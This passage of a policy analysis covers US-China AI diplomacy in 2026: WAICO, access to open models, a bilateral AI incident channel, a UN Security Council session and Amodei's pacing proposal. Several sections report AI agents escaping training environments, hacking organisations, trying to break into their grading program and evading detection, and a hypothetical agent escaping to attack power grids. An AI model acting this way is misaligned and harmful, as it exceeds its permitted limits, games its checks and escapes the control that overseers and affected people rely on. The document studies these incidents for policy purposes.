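Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO. At the Shanghai conference, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership and said the organisation could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI, according to Xinhua. Zhaslan Madiyev, his minister for AI and digital development, signed the WAICO agreement. In November 2025, Madiyev's ministry had announced an agreement worth up to $2 billion for advanced chips from Nvidia, an American company. Kazakhstan seems to want both Chinese cooperation and American hardware, and so far it has not had to choose between them.

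India is not among the members named in accounts of the signings, and it has a long rivalry with China, but its prime minister, Narendra Modi, has spoken about access to AI in much the same terms as Xi. In his opening address to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Modi said that governance was also about "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South". He called for open-source systems and said poorer countries lack "compute power, talent, data, or the financial resources". His government has acted on the shortage of compute by offering Indian researchers and start-ups subsidised time on tens of thousands of graphics chips.

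Chile was not among the countries that signed the WAICO agreement in July. In February 2026 it had launched Latam-GPT, an open model for Latin America that a Chilean research centre developed with institutions across the region. President Gabriel Boric presented it as a way for Latin America to take part in the future economy as a sovereign actor. The developers wanted a model that was more accurate about the region's history and culture than those trained mainly on English text. They built it on Meta's Llama, so this project, too, depended on an American company's decision to publish its model's weights.

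All three want to build things at home and avoid relying on one supplier, but none was asking for AI without rules. Governments can share these aims even if they disagree about China. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

### How widely people abroad use Chinese models

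Nobody can count the users of open-weight models exactly, because a company that runs a downloaded copy doesn't have to tell anyone. Two kinds of estimate give a partial picture.

In January 2026, Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated DeepSeek's market share at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimated that use of DeepSeek was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Among the reasons Microsoft gave were the free chatbot, the open licence and promotion with partners such as the Chinese company Huawei.

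Belarus, Cuba and Russia later became founding members of WAICO, but their figures are poor evidence that people prefer Chinese models, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there. The African estimate is more informative, since people in most of the continent can also use ChatGPT. Even there, most people probably use DeepSeek's own chatbot, which sends their questions to the company's servers in China. They save money but do not gain the independence of running a model locally.

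Downloads are a better guide to which models programmers build with. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. However, a download may only be a test, and the total includes downloads in the United States and China. Both estimates describe 2025. They support the claim that Chinese models are popular abroad, but not that developing countries already depend on them.

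### Chips, dependence and diplomatic support

The Chinese offer is open to criticism because published weights supply only a model. To serve a whole school system, a government also needs chips, steady electricity and people who can keep the model running, and these are scarce in many of the countries that WAICO is meant to help. The organisation's published priorities include training but not a fund for data centres. China is also poorly placed to give away advanced chips while American export controls limit its own supply.

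Models can be useful without being large. AI Singapore designed its Qwen-based model to run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, and a clinic that wants help translating leaflets does not need a frontier model. But a country that wants to train its own models, or run the most capable open ones for millions of people, still needs hardware that few countries make. Open access makes it cheaper to start, but most of the cost remains.

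A second worry is that countries would trade dependence on American companies for dependence on Chinese ones. The risk depends largely on how a country gets the models. In January 2025 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers because of privacy concerns. This arrangement keeps users' data in the country, and DeepSeek could not end it. A government that buys a complete system of Chinese chips, cloud services and models would be much more exposed.

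Downloaded models become outdated, however, and their users rely on the developer to publish better ones. Users may also inherit political censorship that takes skill to find and remove. If MacCarthy is right that Beijing is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, developing countries could have open access only to less capable ones. WAICO would be a better safeguard if its members were promised continued access, but the published summaries contain no such promise.

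Beijing also stands to gain from WAICO. The agreement commits members to "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a standard formula of Chinese diplomacy. If WAICO harmonises technical standards, Chinese companies may find it easier to sell to its members. When China argues at the UN against American export controls, it can say that dozens of countries have joined its organisation.

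That is a real gain for China, but the members do not necessarily lose. Small countries have often accepted help from a large one that wanted their support, and WAICO's members have kept the right to work with others. Attendance at a signing ceremony is also weak evidence of how a government will vote later. Cao and Sun report that, according to the foreign ministry, WAICO will concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. Members will be able to judge WAICO by whether it delivers the training places and joint projects.

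### What the United States offers

Washington's offer to the same countries is mainly a commercial one. On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published its AI plan, Trump also signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. It set up the American AI Exports Program, which works through groups of companies:

1. The companies form a consortium and propose a complete package: chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures, and applications in fields such as health or farming.
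2. They name the countries or regions they want to sell to and the federal support they need.
3. The Commerce Department, consulting other agencies, selects packages for priority support.
4. The government can then help with loans, loan guarantees, investment, insurance against political risk, or technical assistance.

The programme supplies chips, which do not come with open weights, but its packages must comply with American export controls and rules on who may use the technology. Those rules make some governments nervous about American suppliers.

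Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, responded to that concern at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He argued that no country could realistically make everything itself, and that sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology for one's people. He announced that the export programme would include partner countries' AI companies in American packages, and that a branch of the Peace Corps called the Tech Corps would send volunteers with technical skills abroad.

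The American offer is more serious than critics of US policy sometimes allow. A country short of computing power may well gain more from a financed data centre than from a free model it cannot run. But a poor country may be unable to afford the package even with a loan, and owning a data centre does not guarantee future chips or access to a closed model inside it. Chatham House describes the American plan as a search for customers rather than partners, which still fits the basic arrangement.

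American open-weight models, which the White House already favours, would remove part of the problem because Washington could not recall them. The Kazakh and Chilean projects both began with a model that an American company had released. If American companies released strong open-weight models more often, developing countries could get the independence they want without turning to China.

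## The New York talks and Washington summit of September 2026: a channel for AI warnings

Bessent had expected AI talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the Beijing summit, but they did not begin until about four months after it. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. The meeting took place in New York on 20 September, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House. By the end of that week the two governments had announced a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They did not say what counts as an incident or what a warning must contain.

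### The New York talks

On 16 September, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "avoiding shared risks and avoiding bifurcation of our two systems". He expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

Bessent did not explain "bifurcation". In technology policy the word usually means a split into two separate technology systems, one using American chips, software and standards and the other using Chinese ones. It would be surprising for Washington to oppose that, since its export controls push China to develop a separate supply of chips. He may have meant something narrower, such as keeping technical standards compatible.

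His mention of open models is also notable because MacCarthy and Schonander had advised leaving open-source policy out of the talks, though not the security of open models. He did not return to the subject in the remarks that news agencies carried after the meeting.

The meeting at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters lasted about eight hours and also covered trade. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for any situation "that rises up to a national security level from AI", eNCA reported. He compared AI to other cross-border activities, where he thought it important to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to the Dominican Republic Post's *What’s the US–China AI ‘hotline’ that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026).

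The Chinese delegation left without speaking to the press. Xinhua reported only that officials had discussed "issues related to AI", and did not mention whether Beijing had accepted the American proposal. Washington had not made a final decision either. On 21 September, *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026) cited sources who said the decision was Trump's.

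### What the two presidents wanted

Trump had given little sign that he wanted new safety measures. At the UN General Assembly in September, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" for AI and wanted to leave AI rules unchanged. He had also dismissed fears for human survival as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China in the AI race, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) quotes his post "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", in which he argued that his own leadership and regulatory authority were enough protection.

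Xi sounded more cautious. He told Trump on 24 September that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". He also said the technology must develop under human control, as ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported.

But his government did not want to slow AI development any more than Trump did. In an essay earlier in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for limits on the pace of frontier development, and some company heads took proposals to the United Nations that month. The Chinese foreign ministry replied by warning against "fear-mongering". Trump suspected that a slowdown would help China, while officials and state media in Beijing suspected that it would help the United States. The Chinese suspicion had some basis, since Amodei's essay also urged Washington to keep looking for ways to limit Chinese AI, according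 to ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026).

An incident channel was easier for both presidents to accept because warnings do not restrict what anyone builds. It also involves only two governments, so Trump could agree to it and still reject global rules.

### The two announcements compared

The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. China's government released its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews reproduced the lines on AI from both.

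| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on "the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |

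The main difference is the name for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "AI", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference is probably harmless as long as both governments mean the same technology. But "super intelligence" could cause confusion in a formal definition, because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and it could be unclear whether an ordinary malfunctioning model qualifies.

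Both governments refer to the "next" exchange, so they apparently count the New York meeting as the first. Both also wrote that they had agreed to establish the channel, so it did not yet exist.

The two texts are otherwise so similar that officials probably agreed on the wording beforehand. That is an improvement on Geneva in 2024, when each government published a different account, and on May 2026, when only Beijing formally confirmed the dialogue. But the shared wording is very short, and it does not mention Bessent's national security threshold, open models, or the protocol against misuse by non-state actors that he had promised in May. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

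### Why a telephone line is not enough

The idea of a hotline for AI emergencies is older than the Trump-Xi talks. A 2024 article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argued that governments need ways to contain AI incidents as well as prevent them, and that hotlines could help.

The usual model for such a channel is the link between Washington and Moscow, set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The two governments used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. The United States and China announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and have had a separate line between their defence ministries since 2008. These lines have a much poorer record, which Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, review in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Calls on the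 presidential line went unanswered in 1999, after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after two military aircraft collided near Hainan Island. In 2023, after the US shot down a suspected Chinese surveillance balloon, Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary.

China's leaders seem to have treated answering the telephone as a favour they could withdraw when angry. They could treat an AI channel the same way. Elmgren and Koh also note that a call on the defence line takes 48 hours to arrange, which is too slow for a computer attack, and that the people who answer it are not AI specialists.

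### Who would warn whom, and about what

After the Beijing summit, Elmgren and Koh published a fairly complete design for an incident channel. The governments have not adopted it, but it shows how much they still had to decide.

| Question | Announced in September | Proposed by Elmgren and Koh |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | No definition | A sudden event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response |
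| Who decides to send a warning? | Not specified | Each government, voluntarily |
| Who receives it? | Not specified | The State Department with CAISI; the Chinese foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration |
| What must the sender disclose? | Not specified | Nothing is compulsory; messages would contain technical facts, not intelligence or accusations |
| What follows? | Not specified | No enforceable duties |

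The definition is the hardest of these to settle. Elmgren and Koh leave out slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable. They also leave out attacks clearly attributed to a state, because neither government is likely to report its own operations. Bessent's phrase "national security level" would also cover such attacks. For example, it would include a Chinese intelligence service using AI to break into an American government department, which Beijing seems very unlikely to report.

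The threshold also affects how often anyone would use the line. The German Marshall Fund lists several incidents from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face. Models from Anthropic compromised three other organisations in the same month, and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation. None of these incidents obviously needed a large-scale emergency response, so under Elmgren and Koh's definition there might have been no urgent warnings all summer, even though each government would want to know about such events.

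Treating urgent warnings separately from ordinary exchanges would be better than lowering the threshold, which could overwhelm officials with minor reports. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, makes this distinction for the AI industry. Information sharing is continuous and meant for learning, whereas an incident report is a formal notice to a government body about a particular event. Elmgren and Koh base their three-tier scheme on the same distinction. They want technical staff to use the channel regularly for routine matters so that it works in an emergency. The summer's incidents could have been included in those routine exchanges.

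Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that a definition should cover patterns of incidents as well as single events. Ten small intrusions by the same model in ten countries may be more worrying than one large one. They also stress that a threshold is useless if the people who must apply it lack the necessary data.

A government can pass on only what it knows, and a company is usually the first to know. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). California has since introduced a requirement, but it normally gives developers 15 days to report. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a national system for the United States, in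 which developers would have to make a "national security case" before deploying a frontier model and notify a government agency of any incident. Developers still could not report incidents they had not noticed, and Anthropic discovered its models' July intrusions only later.

Elmgren and Koh concede that reporting within both countries is underdeveloped. They would set up the channel anyway, because it needs few resources and building the domestic systems may take too long. That seems right, provided nobody treats a lack of warnings as evidence that nothing has happened.

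Elmgren and Koh suggest staffing the channel like the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which a State Department official runs with a military deputy. In the AI version, the deputy would come from CAISI. They prefer civilian agencies because China has tended to suspend military contacts first in a dispute. Washington, however, has put the Treasury in charge of the talks, not the State Department. The Treasury could keep the political lead, but warnings should reach someone who is available at any hour and can read a server log.

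### A hypothetical incident

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that finds flaws in software. On a Tuesday night the agent escapes from its test environment, takes over rented servers in three countries and starts attacking the control systems of electricity companies, including one in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. Nobody instructed it to do this. With a working channel, events might go as follows:

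1. On Wednesday morning the company's engineers notice the traffic and shut the agent down. Programs that it left on the rented servers keep running.
2. The company tells the US government.
3. American officials decide whether the case is serious enough for a warning. An attack on a power grid would probably meet both Bessent's test and Elmgren and Koh's, although nobody has yet lost electricity.
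4. A duty officer sends Beijing the time of the escape, the addresses of the servers and the signs by which engineers can recognise the programs. The message does not include the model's weights. It may also leave out the software flaw that the agent used, since Chinese hackers could exploit it before the manufacturer has repaired it.
5. The Chinese foreign ministry passes the message to technical staff at the Cyberspace Administration, who alert the electricity company. It blocks the addresses.
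6. Chinese officials ask how the agent escaped and whether there are other copies. The Americans answer as much as they choose to.

The September announcement covered only the existence of the line used in step 4. Everything else depended on company practice, national law or rules that the two governments had not yet written.

Without a warning, engineers in Jiangsu would see foreign servers, some of them perhaps American, attacking the power grid, and they might reasonably suspect the US military. The most valuable part of the message is therefore the assurance that no government ordered the attack. Beijing cannot check that assurance, but Chinese engineers can check the server addresses. If the addresses are correct and arrive early, the rest of the message becomes more believable, because a government that had planned the attack would have little reason to help stop it.

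The channel would work less well if the agent ran on an open-weight model that a criminal group had downloaded. No developer would be watching the traffic, so the victims would probably be the first to notice. Either government could still warn the other about the damage, but perhaps not until the attack was well under way.

Another IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, deals mainly with what happens before and after such an emergency. It recommends regular meetings modelled on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. Officials would agree on definitions and warning procedures, exchange information routinely, and review each incident afterwards. In the Jiangsu case, a review would give Chinese officials another chance to ask the questions in step 6, though they still could not compel an answer.

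### What Track Two participants thought possible

Much of the groundwork for official talks comes from unofficial, or Track Two, meetings. NPR interviewed several American participants the week before the summit for *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Sarah Beran, who worked on China in Biden's White House, recalled how the two countries restored the military contacts that Beijing had cut off in 2022. American officials first tried out ideas, such as the topics and the rank of the participants, in unofficial meetings and then negotiated them formally. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, credited the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons to years of unofficial talks.

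These accounts come from people with a stake in Track Two talks, but they are specific enough to be credible. They also suggest that these talks play a modest role. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told NPR that such talks can "buy time" and prepare for official ones, but cannot replace political leadership.

Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University had joined several AI meetings in Shanghai and Beijing that summer and found a sense of "shared vulnerability". She thought the best thing the two governments could do was signal at a high level that they needed to work together on AI safety and on cyber and biological risks. The presidents came fairly close to that, although the agreed text names no particular risk. She also told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the Chinese side had shown real interest in discussing how to share information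 about AI and cyber incidents. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University hoped discussing how to report emergencies would "build technical confidence over time".

After the summit, experts at a Brookings event on 6 October were still cautious, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments would begin with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and postpone detailed rules on disclosure. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and on how to build test environments that the models cannot escape. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, preferred to discuss standards and guidelines. He did not think arms control was a suitable framework yet, because the two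 sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data.

Chan and Sheehan hoped the November round would produce a regular, structured dialogue and some way to communicate about incidents that cross borders. Chan considered both feasible. The two governments had already announced both in September, so these hopes show that much of the announcement had not yet been carried out.

Most news coverage treated the summit's results as thin. AFP's report, carried by ChinaTechNews, described the visit as more pomp than substance. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press also saw no major breakthroughs, but Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told it that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make relations more durable. Wang has a point, since a warning system depends mostly on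 routine work by officials rather than presidents. But officials need relations to stay calm long enough to do that work, and at the summit Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months.

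## The UN Security Council session of September 2026: companies, scientists and states on control and access

On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump received Xi in Washington, three company heads and a scientist addressed the UN Security Council on AI and international security. According to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), a French official said in advance that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, was to speak first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face were to follow by remote link.

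The council can pass decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reported that the United States rejected international controls on AI at the session, while China called for shared global governance. American officials had proposed an incident channel to their Chinese counterparts three days earlier, so the United States was presumably objecting to global rules rather than to every agreement with another government.

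### What the four speakers asked for

All four speakers wanted better reporting of AI incidents, though they disagreed about much else. The table lists their main requests, based on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

| Speaker | On AI incidents | Other main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
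| Altman | Fast, accurate reporting and classification | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks |
| Amodei | Notice of incidents that matter for global security | Narrow agreements; evaluation and verification |
| Delangue | Global standards for monitoring and disclosure | Wider use of open-source AI |

Bengio was the most alarmed, telling the council that "the dangers are real and imminent," according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He said some agents built by leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He named three threats that no country could contain alone: catastrophic misuse, loss of control over AI systems, and concentration of power.

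Bengio's request for AI that is safe by design goes further than more testing. He wants technical methods that would give good grounds for trusting a system before anyone relies on it. Developers now mostly train a model and then look for bad behaviour, so a clean result may mean only that the testers missed something. No developer can yet offer such grounds for a frontier model, so an agreement on safety by design would at first be about research.

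*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he also called for licensing of frontier AI. Licensing is much closer to a ban than to monitoring, because a developer without a licence is not allowed to proceed. Trump's June executive order did not go as far as requiring licences.

Altman came close to the same idea when he said companies should not build systems unless they can provide strong evidence that those systems can be aligned (made to act as their developers intend), monitored and kept safe. This would amount to licensing if a regulator judged the evidence, but only to a promise if the company did. The standard is awkward for OpenAI, whose models had attacked Hugging Face in July. Altman also told the council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, and that governments accountable to their people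 had to shape them.

Altman's plan for incidents is broader than the government-to-government channel that Washington and Beijing announced two days later. He also wanted secure channels for critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share newly discovered vulnerabilities and threats. An electricity company could then learn of an attack without waiting for a foreign ministry to pass on the message. But every additional recipient could also leak a software flaw before it is fixed.

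Amodei proposed three kinds of cooperation, beginning with the easiest. The first is narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second is a system of evaluation and verification that would let states assess what frontier models can do and check whether others are keeping their commitments. The third is common global standards for testing models for risks of misuse and loss of control, along with a system for notifying governments of serious incidents.

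The biological weapons agreement is a sensible place to start, partly because it would require so little. The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means. A new agreement would add something only if it dealt with the AI models themselves, for example by requiring governments to ensure that developers test whether their models help users make biological weapons and block such help. The convention has no system of inspections, and a short agreement modelled on it would also lack one, so Amodei's second step would have to provide it.

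### The case for access

Pakistan, one of the states that signed the WAICO agreement in July, warned that safety measures must not deny countries technology. Countries that export nuclear technology already restrict what they sell to Pakistan, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they defend those restrictions as a safety measure. A Pakistani diplomat could easily imagine similar restrictions on AI models that are useful in biology, because suppliers might find it simpler to refuse a whole country than to examine each laboratory.

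The warning applies much more to some of the proposals than to others. Reporting incidents does not deny anyone technology, and neither does testing by itself. A licensing system could do so if a few rich countries issued the licences and the rest had to wait. Export limits deny technology by definition, though Amodei, who supports them, did not include them among the three kinds of cooperation he proposed to the council.

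Delangue argued for access from within the industry. He said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning that attackers could have better AI than defenders, and that a handful of companies or countries could have better AI than everybody else. He wanted more use of open-source tools to spread abilities and control more widely. Bengio had a similar worry about concentration of power, although his licensing plan might well leave fewer companies at the frontier.

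His best example was the July attack on his company, Hugging Face. Closed American models refused to help the company defend itself, so it used a Chinese open model.

The reason for the refusal is that defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. A person defending a computer network has to study the attacker's code, find the flaw it uses and work out what it will do next. A developer that sets its model to decline such requests will therefore also turn away some defenders, and it may have no good way to tell defenders from attackers by the text of a request. An open-weight model runs on the defender's own machines, where the defender decides what it may be used for.

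The example supports open models in general and has little to do with China, since an American open model with the same abilities would have worked just as well. It also counts against the assumption that closed models are safer. The attacking agents ran on unreleased OpenAI models, so keeping the weights private had not prevented the attack, and closed models were then of no use to the victim.

Another remedy is for developers to approve trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. But a company that had not been approved would find out only during an attack that it lacked access. Such schemes are also likely to favour well-connected organisations in the developer's own country over, for example, a hospital in Karachi. However, criminals can download the same open model that Hugging Face did, and one successful defence is not enough to establish whether attackers or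 defenders gain more from it.

Delangue argued for openness, but not for less monitoring. He suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did, so that outsiders could learn from an attack. None of the other three asked for this much disclosure, and companies with closed models would probably resist it. Traces can contain customers' data, trade secrets and working methods of attack. Delangue has a business interest in openness, since his company hosts open models. He also warned against letting fear-based narratives and science-fiction imagery drive decisions about AI.

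### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published eleven days before the session, Amodei (2026) made a much more ambitious proposal: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He meant that companies could keep training models but should take enough time to make each one safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had.

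Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study. Two developments in 2026 changed his mind. The first was that AI began to advance much faster from about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face. By Amodei's account, a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading their performance.

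The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that ignores instructions in the same way could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a personal forecast, but it is based on a real incident, and he acknowledges that similar but less severe ones have happened at Anthropic.

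His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as the evaluation organisation METR, continuing access like that of an employee. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
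2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei concedes that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

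Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. In November, Amodei followed up with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the principles cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself.

### Cooperation with China and chip limits on China

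Amodei wrote that the third step, global pacing, "will require cooperation with China", which he called the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He believes such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in People's Daily Online, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

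His company had taken this position before. On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic published a policy paper urging tougher measures to slow Chinese AI. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed". *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July the company again asked for tighter export controls and said Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation.

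Amodei's two requests are more compatible than they first appear. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains his argument that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. If they slowed by more, a Chinese project might overtake them, and Amodei thinks that it would run the risks the Americans were avoiding and could let China dominate democracies militarily. If American companies were nine months ahead, they could spend up to nine months on extra safety work, but Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. The additional time could come from a longer lead, which the chip limits are meant to create, or from a Chinese decision to slow down as well.

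The first method makes the second less likely. On 14 September, before the two presidents met, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times was blunter, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported.

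Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, made the argument most directly, telling the Global Times that Amodei admits pacing needs China's cooperation yet wants to restrict China's access to chips, computing power and models so that America's lead grows. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society made the same point to the Associated Press: if Washington wants Beijing's help with safety while restricting its computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

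These critics could make their case without denying that AI is dangerous, and Chinese officials generally do not deny it. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Chinese experts argued in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) that even the winner of an AI race could not escape its dangers, which is nearly the same case Amodei makes for global coordination.

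Governments have combined pressure with an offer of joint limits before. In December 1979, NATO decided both to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe and to offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. The Soviet delegation walked out in 1983 when the missiles began to arrive. Four years later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles of that range. So a government can coherently press a rival and negotiate with it at the same time. But Moscow knew what it would get from a deal, because the deal would also limit the American missiles.

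The chip limits could work in a similar way if Beijing knew what would end them. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues along these lines that China will refuse any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling trade to obtain a mutual one. Amodei's stated aim, a wider lead in the years he considers geopolitically most important, is harder to bargain over because it gives a reason to keep the limits even if China agrees to slow down.

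Whether the US can keep its chip limits and still reach an agreement with China depends on what the agreement covers. China could accept a ban on AI-made biological weapons, or an exchange of incident warnings, with the limits in place, because neither would affect who is ahead in AI. A joint slowdown would affect that, because Chinese companies would have to hold back while American rules kept them behind. It is difficult to see why Beijing would sign such a deal without some relief on chips.

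Amodei also cannot make the offer himself. Stan remarks that Beijing treated a chief executive's personal essay as White House policy. Trump played down the calls for a slowdown the day after the essay appeared. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the US could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its competitive edge to China, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. The US government already restricted chip sales and was not offering restraint in return. From Beijing's position, only the hostile half of the plan, the chip restrictions, was US policy, which makes its angry reply easier to understand.

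Some Western critics made the opposite objection. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a slowdown would help Beijing. Leavy and the Global Times object to different parts of the essay: he opposes slower frontier development in the US, which would help Chinese companies catch up, while the Global Times opposes tighter chip limits, which would hold them back. Nobody can say with much confidence which effect would be larger.

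### Do safety rules protect the companies that already lead?

Many of Amodei's critics doubted his motives as well as his plan. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who favours exchanges on testing between the two governments, told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies to protect Anthropic from cheaper open models. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of trying to stop open source and concentrate power in his own company. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that a company becomes "strategic infrastructure" when its product is supposed to decide the future of civilisation, and that this raises its stock-market valuation.

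Anthropic has a great deal of money at stake. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it was preparing to sell shares to the public and was ahead of OpenAI commercially. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant this to reassure other companies, though it might reassure small competitors less.

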